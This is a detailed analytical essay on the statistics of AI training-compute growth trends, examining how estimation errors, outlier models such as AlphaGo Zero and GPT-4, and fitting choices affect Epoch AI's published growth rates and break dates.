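Utilisation could cause a drift in the other direction. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose by a factor of 1.1 a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2) among the 22 models in one of its studies that had utilisation estimates. An analyst who assumed the same utilisation for every model would miss this rise. If the central figure held for every model, true growth of 4.6x a year would look like 4.2x. The sample is small and the interval is consistent with no rise, so this only illustrates how an assumption that is reasonable for each model can still bias the trend.

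In its fit to 428 notable models, Epoch AI assumes that its compute estimates are unbiased and that measurement noise does not substantially invalidate the results. With that many models, the assumption about noise is fairly safe. It is much harder to defend the assumption that the estimates are unbiased, because analysts have changed how they estimate compute over the same years that compute itself has changed.

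### GPT-4 as the break point

The estimate for GPT-4 matters far more when an analyst asks whether growth changed when GPT-4 came out. The simplest way to check is to draw one line from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and another from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Because the lines meet at GPT-4, overestimating its compute makes the first line too steep and the second too flat.

Let T₁ be the time from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (2.80 years) and T₂ the time from GPT-4 to Grok 4 (2.32 years). Raising the logarithm of GPT-4's compute by Δy adds Δy/T₁ to the slope before the break and subtracts Δy/T₂ from the slope after it. The difference between the two slopes therefore changes by

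Δy × (1/T₁ + 1/T₂)

Tripling the compute estimate for GPT-4 changes this difference by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. The same revision changes the slope of the single straight line by 0.013, so it affects the apparent break about 30 times as much as the overall trend.

| GPT-4's training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Growth, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Growth, GPT-4 to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 × 10²⁴ | A third of the published figure | 3.1x | 6.3x |
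| 8.0 × 10²⁴ | Low end of Epoch's 90% interval | 3.2x | 6.0x |
| 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Value that removes the break | 4.3x | 4.3x |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Published figure | 4.6x | 3.9x |
| 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Low end of Jensen Huang's range | 5.2x | 3.4x |
| 4.4 × 10²⁵ | High end of Epoch's 90% interval | 6.0x | 2.9x |
| 6.3 × 10²⁵ | Three times the published figure | 6.8x | 2.4x |

With the published figure for GPT-4's training compute, growth slows slightly after GPT-4. Tripling that figure makes growth appear to fall by almost two thirds, and dividing it by three makes growth appear to double. The slowdown disappears if GPT-4 used 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20% less than the published figure. That difference is well within the uncertainty from utilisation alone, so these three models are not enough to establish even whether growth sped up or slowed down.

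An error in the compute estimate for Grok 4 could create a similar false break. If the model's true compute was three times the estimate, growth after GPT-4 would have been 6.3x a year instead of 3.9x. This error would not change the growth rate before GPT-4, whereas an error in the GPT-4 estimate would raise one rate and lower the other.

Fitting all five models slightly reduces the effect of revising GPT-4's estimate. With the published estimate, a kinked line with its break fixed at GPT-4's release gives growth of 4.5x a year before and 4.4x after, so the slight slowdown almost disappears when the fit includes Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok-3. Tripling GPT-4's estimate changes the rates to 5.9x and 2.9x, a slowdown, while cutting it to a third changes them to 3.4x and 6.5x, an acceleration.

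### From five models to eighty

Five models are too few to date a trend break, and the published fits use many more. When Epoch AI fitted a trend to only the five flagship GPT models, it got growth of 10.9x a year, with a 90% interval from 4.0x to 62.6x. It called this trend incredibly noisy and preferred a fit to all of OpenAI's top models, which gave 5.3x a year.

Epoch's table of notable models allows a more realistic test. About 80 of the models released between the start of 2018 and July 2025 were among the ten largest to date when they came out. A straight line through them gives growth of about 4.8x a year. Epoch AI reports 4.2x for top-ten models since 2018, with a bootstrap range of 3.7x to 4.6x (10th to 90th percentile). The gap probably comes from using different versions of the data. It makes little difference here, because the effect of an error depends on the models' dates,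 not their compute.

The next table shows how different kinds of error would change two results from the 80-model fit. The first is the growth rate from a single straight line. The second is the growth factor after GPT-4's release divided by the growth factor before it, from a kinked line with its break fixed at that release. The list of models stays the same, although in practice a large revision might also move a model into or out of the top ten.

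| Error | Change in straight-line growth factor | Change in ratio of growth after GPT-4 to growth before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 three times too high | +0.4% | −6% |
| Grok 4 three times too high | +1.3% | +11% |
| Nine benchmark-based estimates 2.2 times too high | +5.5% | +12% |
| Eleven latest estimates 2.2 times too high | +8.6% | +55% |

With 80 models in the fit, no single error matters much. Tripling the compute estimate for GPT-4 on a steady trend of 4.8x a year would make growth appear to slow from 4.9x to 4.6x, a change too small to distinguish from the scatter of the points. Epoch AI's revision of GPT-4.5, by a factor of 3.3, raises the straight-line growth factor by only about 1%. Epoch gives two growth rates for notable models on the same page, 4.4x in the summary and 4.7x in the regression table. That gap is several times larger than the effect on the straight-line growth factor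 of tripling the estimate for any recent frontier model.

An error shared by several estimates distorts the growth rate much more than an error in one. Nine estimates on Epoch's mid-2025 list were based wholly or partly on benchmark scores, including the since-revised figure for GPT-4.5. The table's factor of 2.2 is the average error in Epoch's test of benchmark imputation. If all nine estimates were too high by that factor, correcting them would lower growth from 4.8x to 4.6x a year.

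The case with the eleven latest models is deliberately severe. An error of 2.2x in all eleven is unlikely because they include Llama 3.1 405B, whose compute is well known. But the case shows how a modest shared error can create an apparent break. If the true trend were a steady 4.8x a year and all eleven estimates were 2.2x too high, growth would appear to rise from 4.7x a year before GPT-4 to 7.2x after it. If they were 2.2x too low, growth would appear to slow by the same proportion.

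The benchmark-based estimates affect the break much less because most of those models came out between late 2023 and mid-2024, near the middle of the period after GPT-4. Higher estimates there mainly raise the fitted line for that period, instead of steepening it as higher estimates at the end would.

As with an average, more data makes the slope less sensitive to a single error but not to a shared one. Suppose that n models come out at even intervals over T years. If only the last estimate is wrong, by Δy on the logarithmic scale, the slope changes by approximately

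6 × Δy / (n × T)

If the latest share p of the models all have that error, the change is approximately

6 × p × (1 − p) × Δy / T

The second formula doesn't depend on the number of models. Doubling the size of the database halves the effect of one bad estimate, but the effect of a shared error on the slope stays the same if the same proportion of the new models has it. A shared error has the largest effect when half the models have it. With seven years of data, a 2.2x error in the later half of the models would raise the growth factor by 18%.

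The usual robustness checks don't detect errors in the compute estimates themselves. Epoch AI found similar growth rates for the top five, ten and fifteen models, and for starting years from 2017 to 2019. These checks change which models are in the fit but not their compute estimates. Epoch also multiplied each model's chip speed, number of chips and training time, where it had all three, and found that the product grew 4.3x a year, close to the 4.2x for training compute. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but for models whose compute Epoch calculated from hardware, both trends use the same chip counts and training times, so a wrong chip count would affect both.

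### Extrapolating from GPT-3

Epoch AI's 2024 check on its growth rates also depends on a few uncertain estimates. Epoch projected training compute forward from GPT-3 at 4x and 5x a year and compared the results with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

The check was partly circular because Epoch had estimated growth of 4–5x a year from data up to May 2024, which included both target models. Epoch acknowledged this and considered how the projection would have looked using only models released before GPT-3. Training compute had then been growing 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, so the projection would have been far less certain.

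The table gives all four rates, calculated from exact release dates and starting from 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3. Epoch published rounder figures for the two middle rates. The last two columns repeat the check for the Grok models, which came out after Epoch's analysis.

| Growth from GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | Grok-3, February 2025 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
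| 3.2x a year | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 4x a year | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 5x a year | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 8.7 × 10²⁵ | 6.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 6.9x a year | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 5.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Epoch's estimate | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.5–4.6 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

GPT-4's compute supports growth of 4–5x a year only if the true value is between 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 is much wider and corresponds to growth of 3.2x to 6.0x a year. If the errors are normally distributed on a log scale, the chance that the true value is in the narrower range is a little under one half. The comparison with GPT-4 therefore barely narrows the range of growth rates that Epoch got from the older data.

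The training compute estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra adds some support, since it does not come from the GPT-4 leak. Epoch's figure implies growth of 4.3x a year from GPT-3, and the highest outside estimate, 10²⁶ FLOP, would imply 5.2x. Both comparisons start from GPT-3, so anything unusual about that model affects them equally.

GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, with about eight times the compute that the 80-model trend line gives for its date. The ratio is between six and seven for GPT-4 and about four for Grok 4. Because this gap shrank, growth measured from GPT-3 to later record holders is slower than growth among the top ten as a whole, which is why the five-model example gives 4.4x a year and the 80-model fit gives 4.8x. The extrapolation tests how fast the largest model's compute grew over time, so a good result doesn't confirm a rate fitted to a wider group.

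The check does rule out more extreme rates. Growth of 2x a year from GPT-3 would have put GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of the estimate, and growth of 10x a year at 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nine times the estimate. Errors that large in the estimate are hard to reconcile with what is known about OpenAI's hardware.

The Grok models are a better test of Epoch's growth rates because Epoch could not have used them to choose those rates in 2024. Both estimates fall within the range implied by growth of 4–5x a year, and Grok-3's still does after its revision. The longer interval also reduces the effect of errors. A twofold error in the later model's estimate changes the implied annual growth factor by 28% over the 2.8 years from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but by only 15% over the 5.1 years from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Grok 4's estimate implies growth of 4.3x a year from GPT-3, and if the true value were between half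 and twice the estimate, growth would be between 3.7x and 4.9x.

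## What published break dates do when models are added or removed

Removing a model from a least-squares fit has the same effect as moving it onto the line that the other models define. This changes little if the model was already close to that line, but if it was far away, removing it can change the fit much more than correcting an ordinary estimation error would. In the compute series, the largest effects of this kind have come from AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two versions of a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017. Much of the disagreement about break dates comes from how analysts treated these two models.

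### Early disagreement about the growth rate

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or growth of 11.5x a year. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, and Danny Hernandez had fitted a line to 15 systems. (The post first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, or 10.8x a year, according to the version quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.)

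Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI chose well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time, and aimed to estimate each one's compute within a factor of 2 to 3. That target was optimistic for at least one of the larger systems, Google's neural translation model. They estimated that the production version had used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the version whose compute they could calculate, so they multiplied by about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100. This step alone could make the estimate 3 times too high or too low.

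In 2021, Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and argued that growth in training compute had stalled soon after that data ended. According to Sevilla and colleagues, GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. They summarise Lyzhov's result as a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020.

Comparing three models shows how much of this disagreement comes from AlphaGo Zero. The earliest model on OpenAI's chart is AlexNet, an image classifier from September 2012 that used about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, used more than 300,000 times as much. Compute grew about 12x a year between those two models but, using Lyzhov's ratio, only about 1.2x a year from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3. Leaving out AlphaGo Zero, a straight line from AlexNet to GPT-3 gives 5.7x a year, close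 to the 5.3x that Epoch AI later found for frontier models from 2010 to 2024.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for playing the computer game StarCraft II, could also have changed the conclusion. One early online estimate put its training compute at 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times GPT-3's, which would have kept growth roughly on OpenAI's trend. It was based on the assumption that DeepMind had trained 600 agents for 14 days on 16 TPUs each. Lyzhov relied on DeepMind's later paper, which described 12 agents training for 44 days on 32 TPUs each, and calculated 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP. A further correction, for confusing single chips with whole circuit boards, lowered the figure to 6 × 10²². The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest, mostly because people interpreted DeepMind's description of the training differently.

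### How much compute AlphaGo Zero used

DeepMind left an important number out of its account of AlphaGo Zero. It reported how many games the program had played against itself and how long it took over each move, but not how many machines had played the games. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) works out the missing number for the shorter of DeepMind's two training runs:

4.9 million games × 211 moves × 0.4 seconds ≈ 4.1 × 10⁸ machine-seconds

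The run lasted 72 hours, so it needed about 1,595 machines. Each had four TPUs, which makes 6,380 TPUs in total.

The longer run lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games, using a network with twice as many layers. The post assumes that each move took twice as long, which gives about 5.4 million TPU-hours and a rental cost of $35 million. If a move took no longer than in the shorter run, both figures would halve. The post does not convert its result into FLOP, which would also require knowing the speed the TPUs achieved in practice.

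OpenAI published no sample calculation for AlphaGo Zero. Its ratio of 300,000 between AlphaGo Zero's compute and AlexNet's implies about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and Lyzhov's ratio between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 implies about 2 × 10²³. Sevilla and colleagues used a higher figure in 2022. A reader of their spreadsheet pointed out that AlphaGo Zero remained the largest model in it until August 2021, so their figure must have been above GPT-3's 3 × 10²³. On that figure, GPT-3 set no record, and the largest known training run did not grow between 2017 and 2020.

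This revision of at least 1.5x is small compared with AlphaGo Zero's distance from the trend. The line through about 80 top-ten models since 2018, extended back a few months, gives roughly 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for October 2017. Estimates of AlphaGo Zero's compute are 250 to 500 times that. Even if its true compute were a third of the lowest estimate, it would still be about 80 times the trend value. The estimated date of a break therefore depends much more on whether the fit includes AlphaGo Zero than on exactly how much compute it used.

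### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues explained the earlier disagreement by dividing the models into two groups. In their data, compute for regular-scale models grew about 4.3x a year, with no clear change around 2016. Large-scale models formed a separate trend that began with an early version of AlphaGo in late 2015. It started with about a hundred times more compute but grew only 2.3x a year. On this view, OpenAI measured rapid growth because its trend line ran from regular-scale models in 2012 to large-scale ones in 2017. Lyzhov's comparison of AlphaGo Zero with GPT-3 used only large-scale models, so it reflected their slower growth.

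The division was partly a matter of judgement. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that gave a similar list. Lower thresholds expanded the group from 20 models to 26 or 32, but growth stayed between 2.0x and 2.2x a year.

They also tried treating all the models as one trend and fitting separate lines before and after December 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. Training compute grew 9.5x a year on the first line and 6.3x on the second, which looks like a moderate slowdown. Yet a single line fitted to the same models from 2012 to 2022 showed growth of only 4.3x a year, slower than either part.

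This is possible because the two lines do not meet. The first ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second begins at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentyfold drop. This is probably because several very large models near the end of the first period, including the AlphaGo models, made the first line too steep, rather than because AI developers suddenly cut their training compute by that much. Without the large-scale models, the drop is only fivefold.

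The AlphaGo models also affected the fit to record-setting models, those that used more compute than any before them. For 2016 to 2022, the paper's table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero and 7.5 months without them. (The text gives one year with them, which does not match the table.) Leaving them out reduced the upper end of the 95% interval for growth from about 40x a year to 4x. It also raised the number of records in the period from seven to nine, because four other models qualified once the two AlphaGo models were removed.

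Newer models have since cast doubt on the slow large-scale trend. The fitted line had reached about 8 × 10²³ FLOP by early 2022. Continuing at 2.3x a year, it would have reached about 2 × 10²⁴ by GPT-4's release, a tenth of the published estimate for that model. Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 is four times that projection. GPT-4 could be an outlier, but Epoch's later fits to the ten largest models also gave much faster growth.

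Sevilla and colleagues warned that the slow growth might be noise, since their dataset included few large-scale models. They also suggested that companies might have trained large models without publishing them. If these unpublished models are concentrated in the later years, their absence can create a false slowdown, and fitting a trend to the remaining models cannot correct for it.

### Epoch's 2024 fits

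In its 2024 study, Epoch AI fitted a straight line, a kink and a discontinuity to several groups of models. The table gives the main results. A negative BIC difference means the fit with a break scored better than the straight line.

| Models | Fit | BIC difference | Break date (interval) | Yearly growth after break (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | Kink | −37.9 | Jan 2018 (Dec 2016–Jan 2018) | 3.3x (2.8x–4.1x) |
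| Ten largest, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | Discontinuity | −44.2 | Jun 2018 (Dec 2016–Apr 2019) | 4.4x (3.7x–5.3x) |
| Ten largest, without them | Kink | −20.9 | Jan 2018 (Oct 2016–Aug 2019) | 4.2x (3.6x–4.9x) |
| Ten largest, without them | Discontinuity | −19.2 | Aug 2018 (Sep 2014–Jun 2020) | 4.8x (3.8x–6.0x) |
| Ten largest language models | Kink | −14.9 | Jun 2020 (Apr 2019–Dec 2021) | 5.0x (3.1x–7.3x) |
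| Ten largest language models | Discontinuity | −15.5 | Jun 2020 (Jan 2019–Feb 2022) | 6.7x (3.5x–9.3x) |
| All notable models | Kink | +6.2 | Dec 2018 (Nov 2013–Oct 2023) | 5.6x (3.9x–107,494x) |
| All notable models | Discontinuity | +9.5 | Dec 2018 (Apr 2013–Oct 2023) | 4.6x (2.4x–162,000,000x) |

The evidence for some kind of break at the frontier is strong. Removing the AlphaGo models nearly halves the kink's lead over the straight line, to 20.9 points, but that is still far above the usual threshold for strong evidence. Both kinds of break also scored better than the straight line in every bootstrap sample, with or without the AlphaGo models.

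The date of the kink is less certain. With the AlphaGo models included, the interval covers 13 months, almost exactly the year in which DeepMind published them. Without them, the best estimate is still January 2018, but the interval widens to nearly three years. Including them narrows the interval mainly because of where these two very unusual models fall on the plot, so the narrower interval is weak evidence of a more precise date.

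Growth after the break is even less certain, ranging from 3.3x to 4.8x a year across the four frontier fits. Over three years, the lower rate multiplies compute by 37 and the higher by 112. With AlphaGo included, the discontinuity scores 6.3 points better than the kink. Epoch nevertheless calls the kink the best fit in its main text and quotes its growth rate of 3.3x, but correctly says in a footnote that the discontinuity is preferred. Without AlphaGo, the kink leads by only 1.7 points, which is too little to choose between growth of 4.2x and 4.8x.

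Epoch's article also labels its intervals inconsistently. For the kink without AlphaGo, Epoch labels the interval around the break date as 80% in the text but 90% in the table's column heading. A note introducing the tables describes their intervals as 80%. Epoch also labels the range of 3.1x to 7.3x for growth among the largest language models after 2020 as 90% in one place and 80% in another. If the intervals are really 80%, the 90% intervals should be nearly 30% wider on a logarithmic scale, assuming roughly normal errors. The range of 3.6x to 4.9x would then become about 3.4x to 5.1x. This difference is modest, but it matters when comparing these intervals with those from another study.

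Epoch also varied its definition of the frontier from the top five models to the top twenty. A trend with a discontinuity still fit far better than a straight line, by 38 to 53 points. This check apparently included the AlphaGo models, because the lead for the top ten is 39.6 points, much closer to the main result with AlphaGo than to the result without it. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are large enough to be on every list, so changing the length of the list cannot show whether the break depends on them.

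### Whether to leave AlphaGo out

Epoch AI gives two reasons for excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero: they were game-playing systems that used most of their training compute to simulate games for data, and they were isolated cases. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, the two models used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model, and the next model of similar scale, Google's chatbot Meena, did not appear until 2020. The dataset it describes contains no later game-playing models.

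These are good reasons if the aim is to describe the growth that led to today's language models, but weaker ones if it is to describe the largest training runs of any kind, which is how Epoch defines the frontier. Epoch excluded these two models as compute outliers and did not exclude game-playing systems as a class, so the models' size evidently mattered as well as their type. The argument about simulated games has become harder to apply because language models now also generate much of their own training data during reinforcement learning.

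Leaving the two models out still seems better for projecting recent growth, because including these unusual 2017 projects lowers the estimated growth rate for the following six years from 4.2x to 3.3x. But the exclusion should be visible, so Epoch was right to publish both versions.

The choice also matters under Lohn's definition of the frontier, because his cut-off is a tenth of the previous record and one outlier can raise it for every model that follows. If AlphaGo Zero counts as the record holder at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, later models below 2 × 10²² FLOP drop out until a new record raises the cut-off. Epoch AI preferred its top-ten rule partly because it is less sensitive to outliers.

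### Notable models and language models

Epoch found no reliable break among all notable models. A straight line scored better than either alternative in the original data, and a kink scored better in only 42% of bootstrap samples. The interval for the break date covers ten of the fourteen years in the data.

The best-fitting kink for notable models is in December 2018, the same year as the frontier break. Growth among notable models then rises to 5.6x a year, compared with 4.1x for the whole period, while frontier growth slows. Whether compute growth sped up or slowed down around 2018 therefore depends on whether the fit includes smaller models. Epoch AI said it could not rule out an acceleration among notable models.

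The upper limits in the last two rows of the table are implausibly high. They probably come from bootstrap samples in which the best-fitting break falls near the end of the data, leaving a short final segment. Requiring at least ten models in each segment does not prevent this, because a line fitted to ten models released within a few months can still be extremely steep.

The straight-line growth rate for notable models is much more stable than the break dates. It was 4.4x a year in 2022, when the database had 98 models released since 2010, and 4.1x in 2024, when it had 333. Adding models therefore matters much less to researchers who need only an average growth rate over the whole period.

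The mid-2020 break among language models depends on which models analysts include. Epoch started this series in June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer. Early language models were small compared with the largest systems in other fields, then grew quickly until they caught up with the overall frontier at about the time of GPT-3. For the ten largest language models, a single trend gave growth of 10x a year, while a fit with a break gave only 5.0x a year after the break. A fit to all notable language models gave 9.5x a year and no reliable break.

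The largest language models grew more slowly after the mid-2020 kink. But the earlier rate measures how fast language models caught up with the rest of AI, so the kink is not evidence that the overall frontier slowed down in 2020. The rate after the kink is also uncertain. A discontinuity fits the data almost as well as a kink and gives growth of 6.7x a year instead of 5.0x, and Epoch acknowledged that growth might be as fast as 7x.

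### The comparison of Chinese and other models

In January 2025, Epoch AI compared the growth of training compute in China with growth elsewhere. It took the ten largest models at each date in each region, kept only the language and multimodal models released since 2018, and excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. This left 49 models from China and 60 from other countries.

Eleven models that Epoch wanted to include, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had no compute estimates in the database. Epoch imputed their compute from benchmark scores and reported that including them did not noticeably change the main results.

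This is good evidence that the growth rates do not depend on benchmark imputation. Epoch would have reached essentially the same conclusions from the better-documented models alone. The result also puts some limit on how biased the imputed values could be. Suppose all eleven models came from outside China, were among the latest of the 60, and had true compute on the trend. If the imputed values were 2.2 times too high, adding them would have raised growth by about 10%, for example from 4.3x to 4.8x a year. Epoch reported a difference of about that size elsewhere in the same analysis, so it would probably have mentioned this one.

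The check compares a fit that includes imputed values with one that omits those models, not with one that uses their true compute. If the eleven models had fallen below the trend, but imputation had overestimated their compute by the same amount, they would appear to be on the trend and the results would not change. The check therefore supports the published growth rates but is weaker evidence about whether growth slowed among the imputed models.

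Epoch's choice of fitting rules made a clearer difference. For models from outside China, its preferred fit was a straight line with growth of 4.8x a year. When Epoch allowed segments with as few as five models instead of ten, the preferred fit had a break in late 2019 and growth of 4.4x a year afterwards. Epoch described the minimum segment size as somewhat arbitrary.

The rule for choosing between fits had a similar effect. Epoch normally chose the fit with the lowest BIC. If another fit was within 2 points, it chose the one with the smaller cross-validation error. If those errors were within 5% of each other, it chose the fit with the fewest parameters. For non-Chinese models, a fit with a break in December 2019 had the lowest BIC, but by less than 2 points, so Epoch applied the tie-breaking rules and chose the straight line.

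| Choice | Outside China | China |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's rules | No break, 4.8x a year | Kink in October 2021, then 2.9x |
| Lowest BIC only | Break in December 2019, then 4.3x | Discontinuity in April 2021, then 3.5x |
| At least five models per segment | Break in late 2019, then 4.4x | No separate result published |
| Largest model only, since late 2021 | 4.2x | 3.1x |

The changes for China are large enough to affect the comparison with non-Chinese models. Under Epoch's rules, Chinese models would need about two years to reach the level of the non-Chinese trend at the time, compared with about a year and a half under the lowest-BIC fit.

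Two other choices ruled out one break and made another less likely to appear. The data began in 2018, so the analysis could not find the frontier break that Epoch had previously dated to January of that year. Epoch also selected the largest models before limiting the list to language and multimodal models, which removed many pre-2020 language models that were still catching up with the frontier. Those models had produced the mid-2020 break in the earlier study. The straight line for non-Chinese models is therefore consistent with that study, even though it found a break.

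Epoch also rejected any fit in which compute suddenly dropped, because it considered this implausible at the frontier. The rule seems reasonable given the twentyfold drop that separate lines produced in the 2022 data. It also means that a group of underestimated models would have to show up as slower growth or scatter instead of a sudden drop.

### What the published intervals include

Epoch AI bootstrapped by resampling the models in its 2024 study, its January 2025 comparison, and its study of growth in chip speed, chip numbers and training time. None of the descriptions of these bootstraps includes a step that varies the compute estimates.

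In each of the 2022 study's 1,000 samples, Sevilla and colleagues multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale. They chose that range because it matched the differences they had found when estimating the same model's compute by two methods. These random changes have a standard deviation of 0.17 in base-10 logarithms, or a factor of 1.5. This is smaller than the error in Epoch's later Confident class, and much smaller than the errors in the Likely and Speculative classes, which cover many closed models.

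Varying the estimates in this way makes little difference when their errors are independent, because those errors already show up as scatter in the data. Adding random noise partly counts them twice.

The change would be small in Epoch's 2024 results. The kinked frontier fit without AlphaGo has a mean squared error of 0.51 in cross-validation. If the unit is squared orders of magnitude, as the wide scatter suggests, models typically lie about 0.7 orders of magnitude from the line. Adding independent errors as large as those in the Confident class would increase this distance by only about 8%. The interval for later growth would widen from 3.6x–4.9x to about 3.5x–4.9x.

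Shared errors are a much bigger problem, and neither kind of bootstrap includes them. If the estimates for the latest third of the models since 2018 were all 2.2 times too high, correcting them would reduce growth after the break from 4.2x to about 3.7x a year. Resampling the uncorrected data would still give an interval centred near 4.2x, because every sample would contain the same error. The random factors that Sevilla and colleagues used would not help either, because they drew a separate factor for each model and the effects mostly cancel out across a large group.

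Resampling gives some indication of how much individual models matter. Any one model is missing from about 37% of bootstrap samples, and any two are both missing from about 14%. The interval of 2.8x to 4.1x for the frontier fit with AlphaGo is therefore based partly on samples that contain neither AlphaGo model. Yet when Epoch removed both models, the estimate was 4.2x, just above the top of that interval.

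Leaving a model out of a bootstrap sample also differs slightly from leaving it out of the study. If an analyst removes AlphaGo Zero before choosing the ten largest models, another model can take its place. Resampling a finished list cannot add a model that just missed the top ten, or one whose compute nobody has estimated.

The intervals also depend on rules that stay the same in every sample. In the January 2025 comparison, Epoch AI repeated its search for breaks in each bootstrap sample, but the published intervals come from the version that required at least ten models per segment, so they do not include the uncertainty from choosing ten instead of five.

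## Whether compute growth slowed after GPT-4

Two of Epoch AI's statements about compute growth seem to conflict for the years after GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, which would be a 56-fold increase over two and a half years. But in September 2025 it said that most of the best-performing models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. A threefold increase over that period is only about 1.6x a year.

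### The largest models and the best models

Both statements can be true because they describe different models. The 5x rate applies to the models with the most training compute, while the threefold limit applies to the models that perform best. After GPT-4, these were often not the same models. According to Transformer, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller.

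The table compares Epoch AI's compute estimates with its figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | Release | Training compute as a multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | No estimate |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 17 or 22 (revised and older figures) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.6 (range 0.5–4.8) |
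| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 10 or 3.0 (revised and older figures) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | No estimate |
| o3 | April 2025 | No estimate |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 7 (range 2.4–9.5) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 24 |

Epoch gives two examples of models below the threefold limit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the OpenAI reasoning model o3, but neither is certain. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model, according to a note that the programmer Willison (2025) posted on his blog. Its compute was therefore no more than 4.8 times GPT-4's, but could still have been 3 or 4 times as much. Epoch has no numerical estimate for o3 and says only that OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If the base model was GPT-4o, the total would stay below the limit as long as reinforcement learning added less than two thirds of GPT-4o's compute.

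The limit also depends on the estimate for GPT-4. If GPT-4 used less than about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within Epoch's 90% interval, GPT-4o used more than three times as much. The broader point doesn't depend on the exact multiple, because even at the bottom of that interval GPT-4o used less than five times GPT-4's compute, and most of the models that competed with GPT-4o for first place in 2024 were probably of similar size.

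Epoch also cited Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as a model that exceeded the threefold limit without clearly outperforming its rivals. This example is less convincing because Epoch's preliminary estimate for Behemoth is 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2.5 times GPT-4's compute, which is below the limit. Grok 4 is a better example of a large model that was not among the best.

The 5x rate is a poor test of whether growth slowed, because it comes from a single line fitted to all the data since 2020. GPT-4 came out near the middle of the period for which outsiders have reasonable estimates. If models are evenly spaced and growth changes at the midpoint, the slope of a line fitted to log compute is the average of the slopes before and after. A fall from 7x to 3.6x a year would therefore give the same fitted rate as steady growth of 5x a year.

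### How much depends on xAI

According to Epoch's figures, the compute used in the largest known training run did not grow between December 2023 and February 2025. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra remained the largest throughout, at 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The closest models of 2024 were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both at 3.8 × 10²⁵. Then xAI released Grok-3, which used at least seven times Gemini's compute, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days later.

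If xAI's models are excluded, the apparent size of the slowdown depends on whether an analyst uses the older estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, which was inferred from benchmark scores, or the higher one that Epoch later adopted.

| Models included | Largest model by July 2025 | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth from GPT-4 to that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.9x a year |
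| No xAI, higher figure for GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.2x a year |
| No xAI, lower figure for GPT-4.5 | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5x a year |
| No xAI or Claude Opus 4, lower figure for GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.8x a year |

Training compute grew 4.6x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so growth appears to have slowed in every row. The slowdown in the top row is small enough that an error in the estimate of GPT-4's compute could explain it. In the bottom row, compute takes nearly two years to triple.

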